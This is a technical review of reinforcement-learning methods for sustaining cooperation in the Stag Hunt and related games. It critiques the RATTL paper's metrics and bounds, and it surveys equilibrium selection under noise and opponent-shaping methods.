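Another difficulty is that the target and the cap both depend on how far the partner's policy can stray from its usual behaviour, which the agent does not know under the problem statement. The formula for β* also contains a constant that the designer has to estimate from trial interactions. The adaptive version therefore needs more information than the simple damping rule, although a designer could guess these values.

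### The Price of Paranoia and the Cooperation Window

Ganguly and colleagues also propose a way to measure the loss from excessive caution. It is analogous to the price of anarchy, which is the best possible total reward divided by the total in the worst Nash equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, the best total is 10 and the worst equilibrium, where both players hunt hare, gives 4, so the price of anarchy is 2.5.

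The Price of Paranoia is the total reward from rational play divided by the total reward when the agent plays its security strategy, which here is always to hunt hare. A dynamic version replaces rational play with the agent's current policy, which shows during training whether cooperation is increasing or decreasing. The paper also uses the name for the number of episodes a robust learner needs divided by the number a standard learner needs.

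The Cooperation Window is the best total minus the total under security play. If both players hunt hare in the second case, the window is 10 − 4 = 6. A pair's efficiency is the share of this window that it captures:

efficiency = (total reward − 4) / 6.

This score is easy to read, with 0 for mutual hare and 1 for mutual stag. But in this game the new price adds no information to the old one. Both are 2.5, because mutual hare is both the worst Nash equilibrium and the result of security play.

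The formal definition has a more serious problem because it changes only the agent's strategy, not the partner's. If the partner always hunts stag and the agent hunts hare, their total payoff is −3. The Price of Paranoia is then 10/(−3), although the paper says it can never be below 1. The denominator is negative whenever the partner hunts stag more than about 57% of the time, which includes every partner worth cooperating with. The measure makes sense only if both players switch to hare.

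Two agents who each hunt stag half the time get a total of 2, because they often choose different actions. This contradicts the paper's claim that any algorithm achieves a total between 4 and 10. Efficiency can therefore be negative, and a pair that keeps trying to cooperate can do worse than one that has stopped trying.

An older measure, the average price of anarchy, fits the purpose better. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* weights the total reward of each equilibrium by the share of starting points that lead to it. In the Stag Hunt here, about 22% of starting points lead to mutual stag under the replicator equation, so the average total is about 5.3. Dividing the best total by this average gives about 1.9. A learning rule that led more starting points to mutual stag would lower this number, but the ordinary price of anarchy would stay at 2.5 because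 it depends only on the game.

### How much damping is best?

Ganguly and colleagues present the choice of β as a trade-off. More damping should prevent collapse, but it should also slow learning. Write ρ for how far the partner's policy may stray, which the paper calls ε, CW for the Cooperation Window, T for the number of episodes and C for a constant that depends on the game. Their upper limit on the expected loss per episode is

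CW(1 − exp(−βρ)) + C exp(β)/T,

and they give the best damping strength as

β* = log(CW × ρ × T / C) / (1 + ρ).

This value does not minimise the limit. Both terms rise with β, so for β ≥ 0 the limit is always lowest at β = 0, which is ordinary policy gradient. The workshop version describes the first term as falling with β, but 1 − exp(−βρ) rises with β.

The stated optimum does minimise the expression if the first term is CW exp(−βρ) instead. This was probably the intended term, since it does fall as β increases. With CW = 6, ρ = 0.1, T = 3,000 and C = 2, the stated optimum is β* ≈ 6.2.

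| | Limit on the loss at β = 0 | Limit on the loss at β = 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Formula as printed** | 0.0007 | 3.1 |
| **With exp(−βρ) in the first term** | 6.0 | 3.6 |

As printed, the formula would guarantee that an ordinary learner loses almost nothing, which contradicts the reason for introducing RATTL. The corrected formula favours damping, but it has no proof and still allows the agent to lose more than half of the window, even at the best β.

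The other guarantee is an upper bound on how many episodes RATTL needs to find a nearly optimal robust policy. The bound is proportional to the number of the partner's actions and to exp(β), and the paper doesn't prove it either. RATTL keeps the ordinary reward objective, so it is unclear in what sense the policy it finds would be robust. The factor exp(β) also looks much too large to describe the slowdown from damping. It is nearly 500 at β = 6.2, while damping shrinks the stag steps to no less than 39% of their size.

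Neither result shows that a pair keeps cooperating. The workshop version seeks a rule that keeps the agent's stag probability above the threshold with high probability, and cites the limit on the loss as the guarantee. That limit concerns average reward, not the agent's stag probability.

### What the experiments found

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a version of PPO with RATTL's trust factor for 3,000 episodes of a repeated Stag Hunt. The opponent did not learn. In every round, they set its probability of hunting stag by drawing from a normal distribution and converting the result into valid probabilities. They compared β = 1, β = −1 and ordinary PPO.

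| | β = 1 | β = −1 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of rounds in which the agent hunts stag** | over 92% | about 10% | 63–75% |
| **Price of Paranoia** | 2.88 | 1.27 | 2.51 |
| **Price of anarchy** | 1.85 | 4.23 | 2.13 |
| **Price of Paranoia with noisy rewards** | 2.93 | 1.34 | 2.49 |
| **Price of anarchy with noisy rewards** | 1.82 | 3.96 | 2.14 |

Both measures in this table describe the trained agents, so a higher Price of Paranoia and a lower price of anarchy are better. RATTL with β = 1 did best on both, with or without random noise in the rewards. We would expect this order if damping lowers the threshold and larger steps raise it.

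The size of the differences is harder to explain. The random draws favour neither action, so the opponent hunts stag half the time on average. With payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, stag is then worth 0 and hare 2, so hare is the better choice. Even the most favourable baseline could not make an agent with β = 1 move towards stag here. At b = 5, stag's damped advantage is −4 and hare's is −3. According to the theory, all three agents should have ended up hunting hare.

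The experiment seems to have used different payoffs from the ones stated. For a trained agent, the Price of Paranoia is its total divided by the safe total, and the price of anarchy is the best total divided by its total. Multiplying them gives the best total divided by the safe total, which is 2.5 in the stated game, but every pair of reported prices gives about 5.3. The reported Price of Paranoia of 2.88 is also too high for the stated game, where it cannot exceed 2.5.

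If the payoff for mutual stag really was 5.3 times the payoff for hare, stag would be the better reply even to an opponent that chose each action half the time, unless the loss from hunting stag alone was more than about 3.3 times the hare payoff. The experiment would then measure how well each agent learned the better action against an unpredictable opponent, and cooperation would not have been at risk. Ganguly and colleagues do not give the number of training runs, so it is also hard to tell how much of the difference was luck.

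Each draw of the opponent's behaviour was independent, so the trust factor had little to adapt to. A slowly changing estimate would have stayed near 50%, keeping κ near 0.8 for β = 1 or 1.33 for β = −1. In effect, the agents took slightly smaller or larger steps after every stag hunt. It is surprising that such a small change would separate 92% stag from 10%, and a run of PPO with a lower learning rate would have been informative.

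An appendix reports further tests with noise in the opponent's strategy. At the higher noise level, all six prices are identical to those in the main experiment without reward noise. The opponent's strategy in that experiment already had the same amount of noise, so this is probably the same experiment reported twice, although PPO's share of stag is 63% in one place and 75% in the other. The lower noise level gave similar prices, with a Price of Paranoia of 2.86 for β = 1, 1.16 for β = −1 and 2.53 for PPO.

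A separate figure suggests the opposite if its labels refer to the same β. It compares agents over 200 episodes with partner noise of 0%, 20% and 40%. At 40% noise, the agents with β = 1 and β = 2, labelled risk-averse, fell to about 50% cooperation, while the agent with β = −1, labelled risk-seeking, kept cooperation above 90%. In the main experiment, β = 1 was labelled risk-seeking and succeeded, while β = −1 was labelled risk-averse and failed.

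β in this figure most likely measures caution in the objective, because Ganguly and colleagues present the figure as evidence for the EVaR paradox. If so, the figure supports their first claim. If 40% noise means that the partner chooses at random in 40% of rounds, a partner who otherwise hunts stag does so 80% of the time. That is enough for a risk-neutral agent, which needs 70%, but not for a cautious one, which needs 94%. The paper's formula would have put the cautious agent's threshold at 74.6% and predicted no collapse.

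But the same figure weakens the case for RATTL, because the risk-neutral agent also kept more than 90% cooperation at the highest noise level, which left little for damping to improve. The introduction to the workshop version says that risk-neutral and prosocial baselines collapse under severe noise. For risk-neutral learners, the only sign of this is PPO's mixed play in the main experiment, and the paper reports no results for a prosocial agent. It also reports no run with an adaptive β, although this is one of its main proposals.

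A better test would start two learning agents at mutual stag and measure how long they keep cooperating. It would need the same baseline for RATTL and PPO, many training runs, and a PPO learner with steps that are always 20% smaller. It would be especially useful to vary how many past rewards go into the baseline. If the account above is right, RATTL should help most when the baseline still includes many past successful hunts, and should not change the threshold when the baseline follows the current average.

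## Do the guarantees hold while the partner is still learning?

Most of the guarantees do not hold while the partner is still learning. Most proofs cover only a partner that stays fixed, varies around a fixed policy, or follows the same algorithm as the agent. A few results cover a partner that learns in its own way, but they protect the agent's payoff and do not guarantee cooperation.

### What each result assumes about the partner

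| The partner | Results that assume it |
|---|---|
| **Stays fixed** | Cooperation thresholds for a single cautious agent; cross-play scores of SRPO and of high-entropy PPO |
| **Varies within a set around a fixed policy** | RATTL's guarantees (Ganguly and colleagues); protection within a transport limit (Lanzetti and colleagues) |
| **Follows the same algorithm** | Convergence to an RQE (Mazumdar and colleagues; Zhang and Mazumdar); the regret bound for large games (Gonzales and colleagues); the larger set of good starting points for prosocial learners (Peysakhovich and Lerer) |
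| **Learns in any way it likes** | The safe payoff of 2 from always hunting hare; Hedge's limit on regret |

The table omits the theorems of Qu, Zhang and colleagues on effort and free-riding because the theorems describe equilibria without establishing whether learners reach them.

Several methods in the third row update all the policies together in a single procedure, rather than having each player learn independently, so no player has to cope with a partner whose changes it cannot see. Gonzales and colleagues compute an equilibrium between all the players at every step. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) does the same with an RQE, and proves convergence in two-player games if the discount factor is low enough. Zhang and Mazumdar avoid solving each game exactly, but every imaginary adversary still requires the other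 player's current action probabilities. Because organising the training this way removes the non-stationarity, caution is only partly responsible for the results.

In their introduction, Ganguly and colleagues rightly focus on how the partner's own learning steps disturb cooperation. But their formal assumption is that each episode's partner policy comes from a set around a fixed nominal policy, which describes a noisy partner rather than a learning one.

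### Why a set drawn in advance fails

A learning partner changes its behaviour in response to the agent's. In the Stag Hunt, the partner moves on average towards stag if the agent's probability of hunting stag, p, is above 0.7, and towards hare if p is below 0.7. A set that the designer fixes before training does not reflect this influence.

Suppose the partner hunts stag 75% of the time, and a robust agent allows for an error of 10 percentage points. In the agent's worst case, the partner hunts stag 65% of the time and stag's expected payoff is 1.5, so the agent hunts hare. Because the agent never hunts stag, the partner learns to hunt hare too, and its probability of hunting stag soon drops below the 65% the agent assumed as its worst case.

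A smaller allowance avoids this problem but leaves the pair exposed to accumulated bad luck. Let both learners start at 0.75 and allow for an error of 5 points, so that stag is at least as good as hare against every partner in the set. They use policy gradient with a learning rate of 0.1 and their current average reward as the baseline. Then, in four successive rounds, one of them hunts stag alone:

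| Round | Who hunts stag alone | First learner's probability of stag | Second learner's probability of stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| **1** | First | 0.714 | 0.755 |
| **2** | Second | 0.720 | 0.722 |
| **3** | First | 0.677 | 0.724 |
| **4** | Second | 0.680 | 0.684 |

No single step is larger than 5 points, yet both learners finish outside the set and below 0.7. The chance that each learner hunts alone twice in four rounds is about 1%, which is not negligible in a training run of thousands of rounds. From here the average step moves the learners towards hare, but it is only about a fiftieth the size of the step after a lone hunt, so good luck may still bring the pair back.

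If a new partner were drawn from the set each round, the same bad luck would do much less harm, because errors accumulate only when both agents' policies change in response to them. The agent's probability of hunting stag might fall to 0.68, but its partner would still hunt stag 75% of the time on average, so the agent's probability would rise again.

Widening the set of partner policies that the agent guards against does not help, because a set that contains everything a learning partner might become includes a partner who always hunts hare, and the robust reply to that set is to hunt hare too. RQE methods centre the set on the partner's latest policy, which tracks changes in that policy but does not predict them. A set that accounted for future changes would have to depend on the agent's own choices, and building one requires a model of how the partner learns.

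### How rare mistakes select an equilibrium

Game theorists have studied the long-run effects of persistent noise. *Evolutionary games on graphs* traces the central concept, stochastic stability, to Foster and Young in 1990. An outcome is stochastically stable if the share of time a population spends there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become ever rarer. Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, showed in 1993 that only the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable in two-action coordination games.

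*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) describes a simple version of learning in which one randomly chosen player at a time reconsiders its action. The player usually picks the best reply to what the population is doing, but occasionally picks the other action by mistake.

With a cooperation threshold of 0.7, stag remains the best reply until about 30% of the players have switched to hare by mistake. A population that hunts hare needs about 70% of its players to try stag by mistake before stag becomes the best reply. In a group of ten, that is three mistakes against seven. If each choice is a mistake with probability e, the long-run frequency of all ten hunting stag, relative to all ten hunting hare, is

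(e/(1 − e))⁴.

At e = 1%, the group hunts hare together almost 100 million times as often as it hunts stag together.

Mohammadi and colleagues give the players an entropic attitude to risk, which changes how many mistakes it takes to end stag hunting. At λ = 0.5 the threshold is 0.98, so mistakes by about 2% of a large population are enough. Optimism has the opposite effect, and once its strength μ exceeds about 0.18, the threshold in this Stag Hunt falls below one half and mutual stag becomes the stable outcome. Their theorems cover coordination games, so they do not apply to the public good game where one contributor is enough.

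However, the long-run outcome can take far longer to arrive than any training run lasts. If the group of ten starts out hunting stag, it keeps doing so for about 44,000 revisions on average. In a group of 100, the chance that 30 players are in error at a given moment is about 10⁻³⁵, so cooperation would in practice be permanent.

The result also depends on how the players meet and revise their strategies. *Long-run behavior of games with many players* stresses that mistakes must be rare enough, and reviews spatial games in which adding a third strategy can almost eliminate one that is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant. *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players* examines a model by Robson and Vega-Redondo in which play moves from the payoff-dominant equilibrium to the risk-dominant one as the population grows, so small groups can do better than the classic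 result suggests.

When two players reply only to each other's last action, a single mistake can end either equilibrium, so the asymmetry disappears. It returns if each player replies to a longer record of the other's actions. With a record of ten rounds, if both have been hunting stag, three mistakes by the partner make stag no better than hare. If both have been hunting hare, it takes seven mistakes to make stag worth hunting.

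### What if contented players make fewer mistakes?

The classic result assumes mistakes are equally likely in every state. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, drop this assumption and get a different outcome. Each of their players holds a belief about the others' policies and plays a slightly random best reply to it. After a long stretch of play, the player may test its belief against what it has observed. If the belief fails, the player draws a new one at random. If it passes, the player still occasionally draws a new one, but less often when its payoff is high.

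Suppose the chance of this exploration is 0.1 raised to the power of the player's average payoff. The chance is then one in 100,000 (0.1⁵) at mutual stag and one in 100 (0.1²) at mutual hare. A new belief can be very different from the old one, so one exploration can start a move away from either equilibrium. The pair therefore stays longest at mutual stag, where exploration is rarest. Wang and Wu prove that, if all players respond to their payoffs in the same way, the rule selects approximate equilibria that maximise the worst-off player's payoff.

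An independent learner could explore less when rewards are good, but the theorem also requires each player to know its own payoff function, keep its policy fixed during each stretch of play, and face others who follow the same kind of rule. Cooperation between the players can harm everyone else. In a market where firms choose how much to produce, the same rule selects outcomes in which every firm earns more than under ordinary competition, if the firms are patient, remember enough and can monitor each other well.

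### Do gradient learners fit these models?

The classic model fits gradient learners poorly. In that model, a player who makes a mistake goes back to its best reply the next time it revises. A gradient learner's mistakes change both its own policy and its partner's, so a few mistakes can add up, as they did in the four-round example.

The noise also fades as the policies become more certain. With both learners at p = 0.99, a lone hunt lowers the hunter's score for stag by about 0.1 times the learning rate, and an accidental choice of hare raises that score by 2.8 times the learning rate. Mutual hare is just as hard to leave. With both at 0.01, a lone hunt lowers the hunter's score for stag by 6.9 times the learning rate, while the successful hunt that would raise it happens once in 10,000 rounds. Stochastic stability requires that the players can always get from any state to any other, but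 learners whose exploration dies out may in practice stay wherever they first settle.

Gradient learners are closer to the classic model when their exploration never falls below a fixed minimum, because they then keep making mistakes at a steady rate. Comparing 30% with 70% still indicates which equilibrium is easier to leave, but the exact odds no longer apply.

*On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (2014) studies a more suitable kind of noise, in which observed payoffs never stop fluctuating. Under this noise, learners do not remain at an equilibrium in which all the players randomise, even if they start exactly there. Two learners who both hunt stag with probability 0.7 will therefore move away from that point in a random direction.

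### When noise helps cooperation

Noise in the learning process can make cooperation more likely in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) trained pairs of agents that remember what both did in the previous round. In one version, each agent receives a reward of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.5 for defecting against a cooperator and −0.2 for cooperating against a defector. Each agent picks a random action with probability e and otherwise takes the action it rates best.

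Only three pairs of strategies can be stable here:

- Both agents always defect.
- Both play grim trigger, cooperating only if both cooperated in the previous round.
- Both play win-stay, lose-shift, cooperating if both did the same thing in the previous round and defecting otherwise.

If one agent in a win-stay, lose-shift pair defects by chance, both defect in the next round and then both return to cooperation. After a chance defection, a grim-trigger pair keeps defecting until both agents happen to explore cooperation in the same round. At e = 0.1, a win-stay, lose-shift pair cooperates in about 82% of rounds and a grim-trigger pair in about 2.5%.

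Win-stay, lose-shift is stable only if an agent gives enough weight to future rewards. Without exploration, a defection gains 0.5 now and loses 1 in the next round, so the discount factor has to exceed 0.5. Barfuss and Meylahn's formula gives a minimum of 0.60 when the exploration rate e is 0.1 and 0.93 when it is 0.3.

To isolate the effect of noise, Barfuss and Meylahn first gave the agents exact averages instead of samples. At best, 40 to 50% of random starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift. When the agents learned from batches of 2,048 or 4,096 actual rounds, the share rose above 80%. This noise comes from finite samples and is distinct from exploration, which had to stay low.

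Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that the cooperative pair withstands noise better than the others. In their simulations, the shares of always-defect and grim trigger first rose and then fell, while the share of win-stay, lose-shift kept rising. This is the pattern to expect if random fluctuations often move pairs out of the first two strategies but rarely out of the third. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, and there is not yet a full theory of these fluctuations. They tested only one way of exploring, and both agents always used the same learning rule with the same settings.

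This finding is compatible with the classic result on rare mistakes, since in both cases noise favours the equilibrium that is hardest to leave. In a Stag Hunt without memory, that equilibrium is both players hunting hare. In this repeated dilemma, it appears to be a cooperative strategy that can recover from errors. Memory could also let cooperation recover in the Stag Hunt, because two win-stay, lose-shift hunters would both choose hare once after a failed hunt and then return to stag together. The agents that Ganguly and colleagues model cannot recover this way because they do not condition their choices on the last round.

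### What no learner can guarantee

Hedge limits an agent's regret against any partner, but this regret is calculated as if the partner would have acted the same way whatever the agent did. Suppose the partner starts with hare and then copies the agent's previous action. An agent that hunts hare for 100 rounds earns 200 and has no regret, because its partner hunted hare throughout. If it had always hunted stag, it would have lost 5 in the first round and gained 5 in each of the other 99, for a total of 490.

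A stricter guarantee would count those reactions, but no algorithm can offer it against every partner. For example, one partner might hunt stag forever if the agent's first action is stag, and hare forever otherwise, while a second partner does the reverse. The agent must make its first move before it has any evidence about which partner it faces. Whatever it chooses, it would lose 3 per round against one of them for the rest of the game. If it tossed a coin for the first move, it would lose 1.5 per round on average against each.

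Useful guarantees must therefore restrict the partner, for instance by limiting how long it can keep punishing the agent for a past action. Even then, learning can take impractically long in games with many steps. Suppose a partner cooperates only after the agent has played one particular sequence of 20 actions, with two actions to choose from at each step. The agent then has about a million sequences to try, and it gets no sign of progress until it finds the right one.

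Obstacles remain even when the partner uses the same algorithm. If some set of learners always reached a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium quickly, a computer could find one by simulating them. But computing one is intractable in general, so Zhang and Mazumdar conclude that no efficient learning algorithm for these equilibria can exist. Policies that depend on the history of play can avoid this problem, but they become more complex as the game gets longer. The RQE results instead restrict the players' caution and randomness.

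### Learning to influence the partner

An agent that uses opponent shaping accounts for how its behaviour now will change its partner's later policy, so it can use the partner's learning instead of treating it as noise. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, as the most notable method that builds the partner's learning rule into the agent's own update.

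The Stag Hunt shows how the idea works. If q is the partner's probability of hunting stag, an ordinary learner's payoff gradient is 10q − 7. Suppose the partner changes q by η times its own gradient, 10p − 7. Raising p by a small amount then raises the partner's next q by 10η times that amount, and each unit of q is worth 10p to the agent. The agent therefore adds a shaping term and follows

10q − 7 + 100ηp.

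At p = q = 0.5, the ordinary gradient is −2, which moves the agent towards hare. With η = 0.05, the shaping term adds 2.5, so the agent moves towards stag. If both learners use the rule and start from the same probability, their threshold falls from 0.70 to 0.47. The shaping term is close to zero near mutual hare, because an agent that rarely hunts stag gains little from a partner who does. This fits the simulations of Shcherbinin and colleagues, in which fewer than half of the starting points led to mutual stag even when the learners accounted for each other's updates.

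Caution gives an agent no reason to hunt stag at a loss in order to change what its partner learns. A cautious agent takes its partner's behaviour as given, or assumes a worse version of it, and responds to that.

LOLA needs the partner's parameters and learning rule. It must also estimate how the partner's gradient responds to the agent's policy, and this estimate is noisy. It looks only one update ahead. Ganguly and colleagues add that an erratic partner makes the estimate noisier still, so shaping the partner's learning might amplify instability. They regard RATTL as a complement to LOLA.

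M-FOS, a later method, treats many of the partner's updates as one long game and learns by trial and error which behaviour steers them well, so it doesn't have to differentiate through them. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that M-FOS needs the agent to update slowly and its partner to update quickly, which cannot hold for both agents at once. Explicit methods like LOLA have a similar flaw, since their model of the partner is wrong if the partner is also trying to shape the agent's learning.

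Advantage Alignment reduces shaping to a change in the advantage that PPO uses. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, which for two players is

new advantage = A + kγ × (discounted sum of the agent's past advantages) × B.

A and B are the current action's advantages for the agent and its partner, γ is the discount factor and k sets the strength of shaping. Suppose an action has A = −0.5 and B = 1, and kγ is 0.5. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the new advantage is +0.5 and the action becomes more likely. If they add up to −2, the new advantage is −1.5 and the action becomes less likely. The agent is thus pushed towards actions that help its partner when its own past advantages are positive overall, and away from them when the total is negative. The method can handle several agents and continuous actions, but it needs an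 estimate of the partner's advantages, which requires some knowledge of the partner's rewards.

Weis and colleagues got cooperation without any of this information. They trained agents with memory on a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. Half of each agent's games were against another learning agent, and half were against a fixed partner whose responses to the previous round were drawn at random. The agents had to work out from the play which kind of partner they faced. Two training methods, one of them a standard independent learner, both led to mutual cooperation across ten runs. Agents ended up defecting if they trained only with other learners or were told which kind of partner they faced.

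The cooperation comes from agents learning to extort each other. An agent trained with varied partners learns to adapt within a single game, and a partner can then extort it by rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. When Weis and colleagues froze one such agent and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. Two extorting agents then trained together, and each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated.

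A shaping agent may therefore exploit a simpler learner instead of cooperating with it, and a fair outcome depends on the partner being able to resist. Players have less reason to extort each other in the Stag Hunt, because both already prefer that both hunt stag, but Weis and colleagues tested only the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their learning agents also trained with others of the same kind, so it is unknown whether they would cooperate with a partner that learns by a different method.
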